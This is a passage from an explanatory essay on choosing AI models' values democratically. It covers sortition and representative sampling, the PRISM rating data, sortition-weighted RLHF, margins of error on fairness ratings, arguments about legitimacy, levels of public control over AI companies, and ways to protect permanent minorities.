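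Leximin doesn't limit high chances like Carl's, which could tempt volunteers to falsely claim a scarce trait. Minimax does limit them, but *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) reports that it often leaves many people with no chance. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes making the draw as random as possible. In the first version of the example, the most random draw has five equally likely pairs, which leaves Emma and Frank with a 20% chance each.

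For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned the leximin result into 1,000 numbered panels and picked one by drawing three digits from lottery machines. Each volunteer could check how many of the 1,000 panels included them. An AI developer could offer the same check, which might help people who didn't get a seat trust the draw more.

Giving every volunteer an equal chance in the lottery still favours members of the public who are more likely to volunteer. If one person has a 1% chance of answering the letter and another has a 4% chance, the first needs four times the second's chance in the lottery for both to have the same overall chance of being selected. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues designed a method that makes this correction, but the organisers have to estimate how likely each volunteer was to reply.

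### From assemblies to training data

The people who rate a chatbot's answers during training are also a sample, though developers rarely choose them at random. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated their answers for a public dataset called PRISM. Researchers have since moved on from those models, but the dataset is still useful for studying how the choice of raters affects which model gets the highest ratings.

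Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) found in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that rankings of AI models changed with the people in the sample. One Google model ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and a model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Even random groups of 100 people often disagreed about which of the top ten models was best.

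Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. When the group was 100 white Americans rather than 100 people from the whole US sample, the average American in the sample was slightly more satisfied with the chosen model, but non-white people were less satisfied. Average satisfaction can therefore hide a minority's loss, as can average ratings of fairness.

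When US participants saw the most popular model beside three random others, they chose it 45% of the time, well above the 25% expected by chance but still less than half. Any developer who offers a single model should expect many people to prefer a different one, however carefully it chooses its sample.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used leximin to choose whose PRISM ratings should train a model. From 1,394 raters, they drew a panel of 145 that approximately matched US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. This was the largest panel that could meet all the quotas.

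The researchers trained one version of a small Llama model only on the panel's ratings. They trained another on everyone's ratings, weighted by each person's chance of selection. In the six-person example, this weighting would make Carl's ratings count three times as much as Ruth's, because his chance is 75% and hers is 25%.

To judge the results, the researchers generated 40 questions about each of the 75 principles that Huang and colleagues had drawn from a US public sample. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers by how well they followed the principles. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the panel version won 61.8% of the time against a version trained on all the ratings, and the weighted version won 52.0% of the time against that same version, where 50% would be a tie.

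Something other than representativeness probably explains much of the larger figure. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted method has the same training objective as the panel method averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw. If representativeness were the whole explanation, the two methods should do about equally well on average. But the panel result comes from a single draw, which may have been lucky. The panel model was also trained on its much smaller set of ratings about 20 times over, compared with twice for the full set. When Sana and colleagues retrained it for fewer steps, it still came first, by a smaller margin, but they used the same panel. Repeating the experiment with several panels would show how much the result depended on the draw.

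The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest, since only 56 of its 145 members were in PRISM's US group. Sana and colleagues did not measure participants' sense of fairness, and a model can follow publicly chosen principles more closely without seeming any fairer to the people who voted against them.

### Sharing a view or sharing an age

Organisers mostly match samples on demographic traits because official statistics cover them and people can report them easily. But a religious woman may not feel represented by a woman of her own age who thinks religion has no place in a chatbot.

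Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, tested what makes people feel represented. They showed UK participants from Prolific pairs of imaginary assembly members and asked which would represent them better. The profiles listed gender, age, ethnicity, disability, education, region and type of area, plus political party for a general assembly or concern about the climate for an assembly on climate change. A second survey included both.

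Shared party mattered most in the general assembly. The published results imply that when only one of the two people shared the participant's party, participants picked that person about 77% of the time. In the climate assembly, the figure for shared climate concern was about 79% when the profiles left out party. When the profiles included both, the figures were about 69% for party and 64% for concern, and both mattered more than any demographic trait.

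Demographics mattered more to some participants than to others. Participants under 30 were 21 percentage points less likely to choose someone from a different age group for the general assembly. Women were 12 points less likely to choose someone of a different gender, and men were 5 points less likely.

Participants were told in the survey's introduction that someone "with a similar background and lived experiences" could represent them. If anything, this should have encouraged them to choose by background, so their preference for shared views is fairly convincing. Some objected to the whole approach, including one who wrote "I couldn't care less about my representative's background". When asked in the second survey what else would help, participants most often suggested qualities such as listening and openness, while thirteen mentioned personal values or religion.

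However, these participants judged individuals rather than whole panels. Someone might want one member who thinks as they do and still want the panel as a whole to include people of every age and ethnicity. One participant made a similar distinction, saying that ethnicity, gender and disability mattered for including those groups but not for the participant's own representation.

Matching the usual traits might still be enough if it also balanced people's views. Kalayci and colleagues tested this by treating their 1,151 first-survey participants as a small population and drawing panels of 40 from it. They measured how much each panel's mix of climate concern differed from the population's. The figures below give the average error as the number of seats that would have to go to someone with a different level of concern to match the population.

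| How they drew the panel | Seats out of place, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| At random | 3.8 |
| Quotas on seven demographic traits | 3.8 |
| Demographic quotas plus party | 3.6 |
| Demographic quotas plus party and climate concern | 1.4 |

Demographic quotas did no better than chance. Adding party to the quotas barely helped, although supporters of different parties differed in their climate concern. Party accounted for only about 7% of the variation in that concern, so even a perfect balance of parties leaves most of the variation to chance.

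Unlike in real recruitment, nobody in this simulation could refuse to take part, so the errors in the table come from chance alone. They would be larger if unconcerned people seldom volunteered, as in Climate Assembly UK.

Organisers of an exercise on AI values could set quotas for participants' views on the question being decided, such as whether a chatbot should offer religious guidance. They would first need a good survey of how common each view is in the population. They would also have to decide which views deserve a quota, and participants whose values lost might reasonably suspect that this decision had shaped the result.

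### People who like AI

Attitude to AI is probably the most worrying trait to leave out when drawing samples for exercises on AI. Some of the teams that OpenAI funded found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how AI models behaved. Most teams also had serious difficulty reaching people with little internet access. A team in the Philippines found that speech recognition tools worked poorly with several local languages, so even when people took part, their views could be harder to capture.

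Such a tilt could easily change a published result. Take the Collective Dialogues policy on medical advice, with its 87% support among people more excited than concerned about AI and 54% among the more concerned. Suppose that 60% of a sample is excited and 40% concerned, while the public is the other way round:

- Support in the sample: 0.6 × 87% + 0.4 × 54% = 74%
- Support in the public: 0.4 × 87% + 0.6 × 54% = 67%

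The sample overstates support by 7 points. A fairness rating could be overstated in the same way, since people who like AI may be more likely to trust a chatbot that interviews them and a company that asks for their views. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect. Organisers could find out cheaply by asking participants about AI before the exercise begins and comparing their answers with those from a probability sample.

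### The margin of error around 89%

Chance adds a further error, and this one is easy to calculate. For a random sample of n people in which a share p says yes, the margin of error at 95% confidence is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The 89% figure from the moral graph trial is most likely the share of respondents who thought their card was in a fair position. If all 500 participants answered, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11/500), or about 3 percentage points either way. For the same 89% in a subgroup of 60 people, the margin is about 8 points.

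| Who answered | Share who said "fair" | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 participants | 89% | 3 points |
| A subgroup of 60 | 89% | 8 points |
| A subgroup of 60 | 50% | 13 points |
| A subgroup of 20 | 50% | 22 points |

Losers and minorities usually have the widest margins of error because there are usually fewer of them and they are likely to be more divided about the result. The margin is largest when opinion splits evenly. In the moral graph trial, most participants probably lost, so losers as a whole would have been a large group. But each card had only about six holders on average, far too few to estimate how people with Ruth's value felt.

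Comparing losers with winners is harder still, because both groups' ratings are uncertain. If 60 of 500 participants saw their value lose and both groups gave ratings near 89%, the margin of error for the difference would be about 8 points. A study of that size would usually fail to detect a true difference of 5 points.

To measure an 89% rating among losers to within 3 points, researchers would need about 420 losers. If losers made up 12% of participants, that would take a sample of about 3,500. It would be cheaper to recruit extra people whose values seem likely to lose, then give each of them less weight in the overall figure. Giving more weight to a small group doesn't make the estimate of its opinion more precise. If a sample has 10 religious participants and researchers count each one three times, the group has the influence of 30 people, but the estimate of its opinion is still based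 on 10.

All these margins hold only for a random sample in which everyone answers. They don't cover errors that arise because some people never joined the panel, participants misunderstood a question, or opinions changed. Many of the teams OpenAI funded found that public opinion shifted often, sometimes from one day to the next. A larger sample doesn't fix these problems. With 5,000 people from the same online panel, the margin around 89% would shrink to less than 1 point, but if the members' fondness for AI raised the figure by 7 points, it would still be 7 points too high.

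## Whether judged fairness makes a choice of AI values legitimate

Suppose a developer repeats the moral graph trial, surveys the losers separately, and finds that 89% of them call the result fair. The developer wants to train its chatbot on the winning values and tell Miriam, who took no part, that the choice was legitimate. Its argument would be:

- A sample of the public stood in for everyone affected by the choice.
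- The members of the sample, including those whose values lost, judged the process and the outcome fair.
- A developer may apply a choice to everyone if such a sample judges it fair.
- So the chosen values are legitimate.

The conclusion has to be about normative legitimacy, since a survey of users could settle whether people believe the choice is legitimate. All three premises face serious objections, though some prove less than they seem to.

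### Standing in for everyone

Five hundred Americans do not represent the users of a worldwide product well. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. The United States has about 340 million people, so most of those users must live elsewhere.

The developer could apply the Americans' choice only in the United States, or it could recruit worldwide. But if it allocated 500 seats by population, India would have about 90 and Ireland would usually have none. Irish users would then get values that nobody in Ireland had helped to choose.

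Landemore, a political theorist who advised OpenAI's grant programme, accepts that a document based on an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy. But early democratic constitutions also excluded people, including all women, and later generations corrected them instead of declaring them void. This is a good reason to start before the sample is perfect, but a weaker reason to call the first result legitimate, because the people those constitutions excluded had good grounds to reject them until they were corrected.

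Miriam could also object that she never authorised anyone to choose for her, however closely the sample resembled her. The best answer is to compare the sample to a jury. Defendants don't authorise the particular people who try them, but jurors still have authority because the law sets up the jury system and elected legislators can change it. Likewise, the public would need to authorise only the method, not each sample.

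That works if a legislature or a referendum has approved the method. When a company sets up a sample on its own, only the company has authorised it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, similarly argues that court-like procedures can justify how a company applies its private rules, but not why the company should be the one to make them.

A vote on how to choose an AI's values would need rules too, and someone could reasonably reject those. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) calls this the bootstrapping problem. Leaving the choice to experts or company executives raises the same problem, since people can ask who chose them. No method avoids it entirely, but a method has a better claim to legitimacy if people can later change it.

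### What a judgement of fairness is worth

No exercise has published losers' fairness ratings separately, so the claim that losers judged the result fair is still unproven. Even if it were true, it would do little to show that the choice was legitimate if losers would have called almost any result fair.

GPT-4 wrote the stories in the moral graph trial, and opposite stories might have persuaded participants to approve the opposite ranking. Persuasion isn't a defect in itself, since Ruth may have changed her mind for a good reason, but it matters whether she would still approve after hearing the other side. Organisers could test this by showing half of the losers the best case against the result before asking whether it was fair. If 85% of them still said yes, the 89% figure would look reliable, but if only 50% did, it would mostly reflect which side people had heard last.

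Another is that the participants had little at stake. This can help people judge a process better, which is why courts exclude judges with an interest in the case. But the participants may stop accepting the choice once the values have real consequences.

Participants may also not know what the alternatives were. Ruth saw where her card ranked under one counting method, and might have judged the result differently had she known that another method would rank it higher. AI summaries can hide alternatives too. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites research by Zhu and colleagues which found that language models' summaries systematically under-represent minority views, so Ruth might call a process fair because she doesn't know that a summary left out her view. Voters rarely know how other systems would have counted their votes either, but election rules are public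 and critics have years to challenge them. An exercise that lasts 15 minutes doesn't allow time for this, so organisers have to show participants what the alternatives were.

Abiri works in a tradition that holds that legitimacy requires only belief, and defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that its use is rightful. Even on this definition, a sample's ratings are the wrong evidence, because the people subject to the chatbot's rules are its users.

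### Fairly chosen and still wrong

A group can choose a bad rule by a fair process. In some countries, most adults believe that a proper upbringing requires physical punishment, as do about 30% of adults worldwide, according to UNICEF figures cited in *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026). A representative sample of adults in such a country could choose a chatbot that advises parents to hit a child who refuses to do his homework. Even the adults who voted against the rule might call the result fair, but the children who would suffer the consequences would not have been in the sample.

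Kazeev and Phan argue that the legitimacy of a process is distinct from the quality of the norms it produces, since majorities have often endorsed discrimination. They want AI developers to start with competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as minimum requirements that no preference can override. *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly treats people's preferences as evidence of how an AI system should behave, but not as the final standard.

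Defenders of democratic alignment have several answers, the simplest being that a legitimate decision can be mistaken. People often have reason to obey a bad law passed by a fairly elected parliament while they campaign to change it. So an example of a bad result shows that the process can go wrong, but it doesn't show that the results lack authority.

Steingrüber and Baum set out a deeper answer, though they don't fully endorse it. If we knew which values were right, a developer could justify its choice by showing it was correct. But reasonable people disagree about values, and even about whether there are correct answers. Democratic approaches try to justify the choice by giving everyone affected a say. If a critic then calls the result wrong, that may be just one more view among those in dispute.

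A third answer is that large groups tend to be right. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 84% of the time if each voter has a 55% chance of being right, but only about 16% of the time if each has a 45% chance. Participants who all read stories by the same language model aren't judging independently. As Steingrüber and Baum point out, the theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, which fits badly with the uncertainty that motivates democratic approaches.

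The argument from uncertainty is strongest for questions like Ruth's. Kazeev and Phan accept that for many value trade-offs, no outside benchmark shows that either side is right, and they think an AI system should then present a range of reasonable views. Whether to point the Christian girl to scripture is probably one of these trade-offs. Uncertainty is a much weaker defence of advice to hit children, because there is strong evidence of harm and the children had no vote. A fair process can therefore give a developer some authority to apply contested values, but only within limits that protect people's basic interests, including those of people who could not take part.

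### Whether users can leave

A developer might reply that it doesn't need anyone's permission. Customers don't vote on what a vegan supermarket sells, and they can shop elsewhere if they want meat. Steingrüber and Baum apply this reasoning to an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. The refusal coerces users only if they can't easily buy meat some other way, for instance because every shop requires that assistant. If several AI systems with different values are available, there is much less need for a democratic justification.

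How easily people can leave is disputed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) describes users as having neither exit nor voice. That goes too far for someone choosing between free chatbots on her phone, but it may be true for a pupil whose school requires a particular one. Many chatbots could also offer little choice of values. If five developers each consulted a representative sample of the same public and adopted the majority's values, people who disagreed would find the same values in all five chatbots.

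Ruth's objection is partly about how the chatbot advises other people, such as her niece. Nobody is coercing Ruth in those conversations, but she may still deserve a say. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, think the case for deciding democratically is stronger when the decision affects third parties, when they can't easily avoid the effects, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost of the process. A single answer to the niece might not meet this standard, but a default that influences millions of young people could.

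### Who controls the exercise

Even in a perfectly representative sample, people can answer only the questions they are asked. The sponsor usually chooses those questions and often decides which answers to use. Ovadya and colleagues define six levels of democratic control by how much of this power the sponsor gives up.

| Level | What the public process does | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
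| L0 | Nothing | The whole decision |
| L1 | Informs the decision | Choice of question, interpretation and final decision |
| L2 | Produces a rule that applies by default | Power to amend or veto it on grounds set in advance |
| L3 | Produces a binding rule | Choice of question, and refusal only if the rule isn't feasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically under set conditions and binds the company | Choice of the conditions and subject |
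| L5 | Also decides when and how to use public processes | No control over that subject |

Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's forums on AI at L1, and consider Anthropic's exercise with 1,002 Americans arguably a move from L0 to L1. By the same definitions, OpenAI's 2025 study and the Snohomish County assembly are also at L1, because OpenAI and the county council kept the final decision. The highest level Ovadya and colleagues give to any real example is L4, for the Meta Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts. The board is a court-like body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, but it was not designed to represent the public, and its wider policy advice doesn't bind the company.

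The level determines what a fairness rating refers to. At L1, Ruth can judge whether the company consulted her fairly, but the company has not yet written the rules, so her approval of the consultation doesn't extend to whatever staff decide afterwards. At L3, she would be judging the decision itself.

Even a binding process can leave the sponsor with most of the power. Suppose a developer faces ten contested questions, puts three of them to the public and promises to follow the results. Participants could judge all three results fair while the developer's staff decide the other seven questions.

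The wording of a rule also leaves room for choice. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* discusses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that rules in ordinary language are clear in some cases and vague in others, where judges have to make a fresh choice. If the public adopts the rule "Respect the user's faith", someone still has to decide whether the chatbot should tell the Christian girl about her medical options.

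Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving the public more control is risky if it binds a company to the decision of an uninformed or unrepresentative group. L2 may be a reasonable next step, since the company keeps a veto but has to say in advance how it will use it. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could have reached this level by setting criteria beforehand for accepting or rejecting the public's principles. Losing participants could then check whether the company had followed its own criteria.

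### Who decides now

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic decide their models' values. OpenAI says dozens of its employees have contributed text to the Model Spec. The company has also made many changes to it in response to public feedback.

OpenAI gives a good reason why someone has to choose an AI's values: in ethics, "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". But it doesn't want its models to accept or refuse instructions based on the company's view of what is good for society, because that would make OpenAI a judge of morality. So it lets users and developers change many defaults. OpenAI still decides which rules they can't change, though, and that is also a moral judgement.

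According to Landemore, Anthropic's January 2026 constitution also came from a small internal team, with input from Claude and some outside experts but not from Claude's tens of millions of users.

Governments have not taken over these decisions. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also creating a body to coordinate safety testing and incident reporting. They say they modelled it on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. Unlike that organisation, the new body has no public agency overseeing it. Both efforts are about safety more than values, but they too leave the main decisions to executives and officials, without a public vote.

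Some critics think that public exercises help companies justify decisions they have already made. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, quotes Elettra Bietti's warning that companies use the language of ethics as an "acceptable façade" for regulating themselves. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that online platforms can generate engagement without giving people real influence. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy, some of it funded by AI companies, for focusing narrowly on sortition and deliberation.

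The results so far partly support these critics. Only one principle from Anthropic's exercise reached Claude's constitution, but OpenAI did change the Model Spec after its study. Ovadya and colleagues think it is often more useful to compare a company with its competitors or its past behaviour than with an ideal. They also argue that gaps between democratic promises and reality have been a major force for reform. If so, when a company exaggerates the public's role, its critics can hold it to that claim.

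### Proposals for taking control from the companies

In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri proposes that the public of each country should help write an AI constitution, and that developers should have to use it to train every leading model operating there. The process would have four stages:

1. The government teaches the public about AI and what an AI constitution does.
2. People contribute ideas and concerns through hearings and online consultations.
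3. A smaller group of experts, policymakers and representatives of interested groups drafts the text, largely in private.
4. The public debates the draft and ratifies it, for example in a referendum.

People who thought an AI system had violated the constitution could take their case to an AI court. The court's rulings would guide the training of later models, since constantly retraining existing ones would be too expensive.

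This plan would answer several of the objections. Miriam could vote in the referendum, and Americans wouldn't be choosing for Ireland. But losing would be more serious, because if every leading model in a country has to follow one constitution, Ruth can't switch to a chatbot with different values. An authoritarian government could also use such a system to put its own values into every chatbot and claim that the public had chosen them.

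Landemore wants to consult the whole world in three stages. AI models would first interview huge numbers of people online and produce a draft within months, with results broken down by region. People would then discuss the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global citizens' assembly that could approve, change or replace the earlier text. The plan begins on AI companies' own platforms because no government can reach as many people. This makes it quick but gives the companies considerable influence over the first draft. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies don't control the process.

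In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang call for a global citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. The essay is about the speed of AI development rather than chatbots' values. Companies and countries might prefer to slow down together, but each fears that the others will race ahead. Outside evaluators can't fully reassure them if the companies hire the evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves. Similar reasoning applies to values, since Ruth has more reason to trust a result if the developer didn't choose the question or the people who counted the votes.

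Democracy Without Borders presents an earlier proposal by Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas for a worldwide citizens' assembly to replace or join OpenAI's appointed board. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, calls for community assemblies and global deliberation in international AI governance. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are good at setting values and reviewing whether institutions followed them, but not at diagnosing technical failures. On that view, choosing a chatbot's values is a suitable task for an assembly.

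An independent assembly could choose its own questions and members and still produce a report that every developer ignores. To have any power, it would need a law or contract obliging developers to act on its decisions, and access to the models to check that they had.

### People who always lose

So far, the argument has been about a single choice. A developer makes many, and it matters a great deal whether the same people lose each time. Suppose that 11% of users object to the result on each of ten questions. If their objections are independent, the share who object at least once is

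1 − 0.89¹⁰ = 0.69, or 69%

If the objectors are the same people every time, only 11% ever lose, but they lose on all ten questions.

| Number of losses out of ten | Independent objections | Same people every time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 89% |
| One | 39% | 0% |
| Two | 21% | 0% |
| Three or more | 9% | 11%, all with ten losses |

In both cases, people lose 1.1 times on average, and a developer that reported acceptance on each question would publish the same 89% figures. Mixtures of the two cases would also produce these figures. For example, if 5% of users always lost and the other objections were spread independently among everyone else, about 51% of users would lose at least once.

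The first case is easier to defend, although far more people lose. Almost everyone gets their way on most questions, so they have reason to accept an occasional loss in return for others doing the same. The 11% who always lose get nothing in return, and their votes never change a result even though they count equally.

Always losing isn't necessarily unfair. People who want a chatbot to teach that the earth is flat should lose every time. Always losing is more serious when the minority's view is reasonable and the rules affect something central to their lives, as religion is for Ruth. Such a permanent minority has a strong objection to the claim that a fair process entitles the majority to decide everything.

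Existing exercises could easily miss such a minority. In the moral graph trial, each participant answered only one of three questions, so nobody could lose twice. Organisers who recruit new people for every exercise have the same problem. To detect such a minority, they would need to ask the same people many questions and publish how many lost on most of them.

### What would help permanent minorities

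Personalisation would help with questions that affect only a user's own conversations. If six of the ten questions were like this, letting people choose their own settings would cut a permanent minority's losses from ten to four. The other four would be about how the chatbot treats other people or what it refuses to do for anyone.

Offering several defaults would help people who never change their settings. A new user could choose, for example, between a chatbot that draws on her religion and one that leaves religion out unless she asks. The developer would still decide which defaults to offer, and a group of 11% is more likely to get one than a group of 1%. If the defaults came from different companies, people would also need a way to take their data with them. Ovadya and colleagues note that moving between AI systems can be difficult, especially when the systems are built into devices.

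Where everyone has to share one rule, a minority could still win some of the time. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) proposes a way to make a series of decisions proportional. In a simple proportional system, a group of 11% would get its way on about one question in ten. That is a real improvement on never winning, but the system works best when the questions matter about equally. For example, winning on how the chatbot discusses homework won't make up for Ruth's loss on abortion.

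Minorities could also have the power to block some options. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) adapts a rule by the economist Hervé Moulin that gives each group blocking power in proportion to its size. Under Moulin's rule, if 100 people choose among ten options, any 11 who all rank the same option last can block it. In the paper's version, a minority's blocking power also depends on how many people approve of the option. This would protect a minority from the result it likes least, though it might still dislike the one that wins.

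Rights that no vote can override offer stronger protection. For example, users could have a right to accurate information about their own religion, and children a right not to have a chatbot recommend violence against them. But it is hard to decide who should write the list of rights. If the developer writes it, the developer regains much of the power it gave to the public. A list based on existing human rights law would at least come from outside the company. The list should also be short, because each added right leaves less for the public to decide.

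Appeal and revision would help when a rule turns out badly. Abiri wants people to have an accessible way to challenge AI decisions, an impartial reviewer, and remedies that can correct both the decision and the rule behind it. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a technical method for keeping a model's values up to date. The method uses models of different people's preferences as a jury that votes on possible AI decisions. Developers can add jurors as society's values change, without repeating the most expensive parts of training.

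A permanent minority with 11 of 100 seats on the jury would still lose every majority vote. An appeal would help Ruth if the chatbot had misapplied a rule, or if the reviewer could strike down a rule that violated her rights. If the reviewer could only send the question back to the same majority, Ruth would probably lose again.
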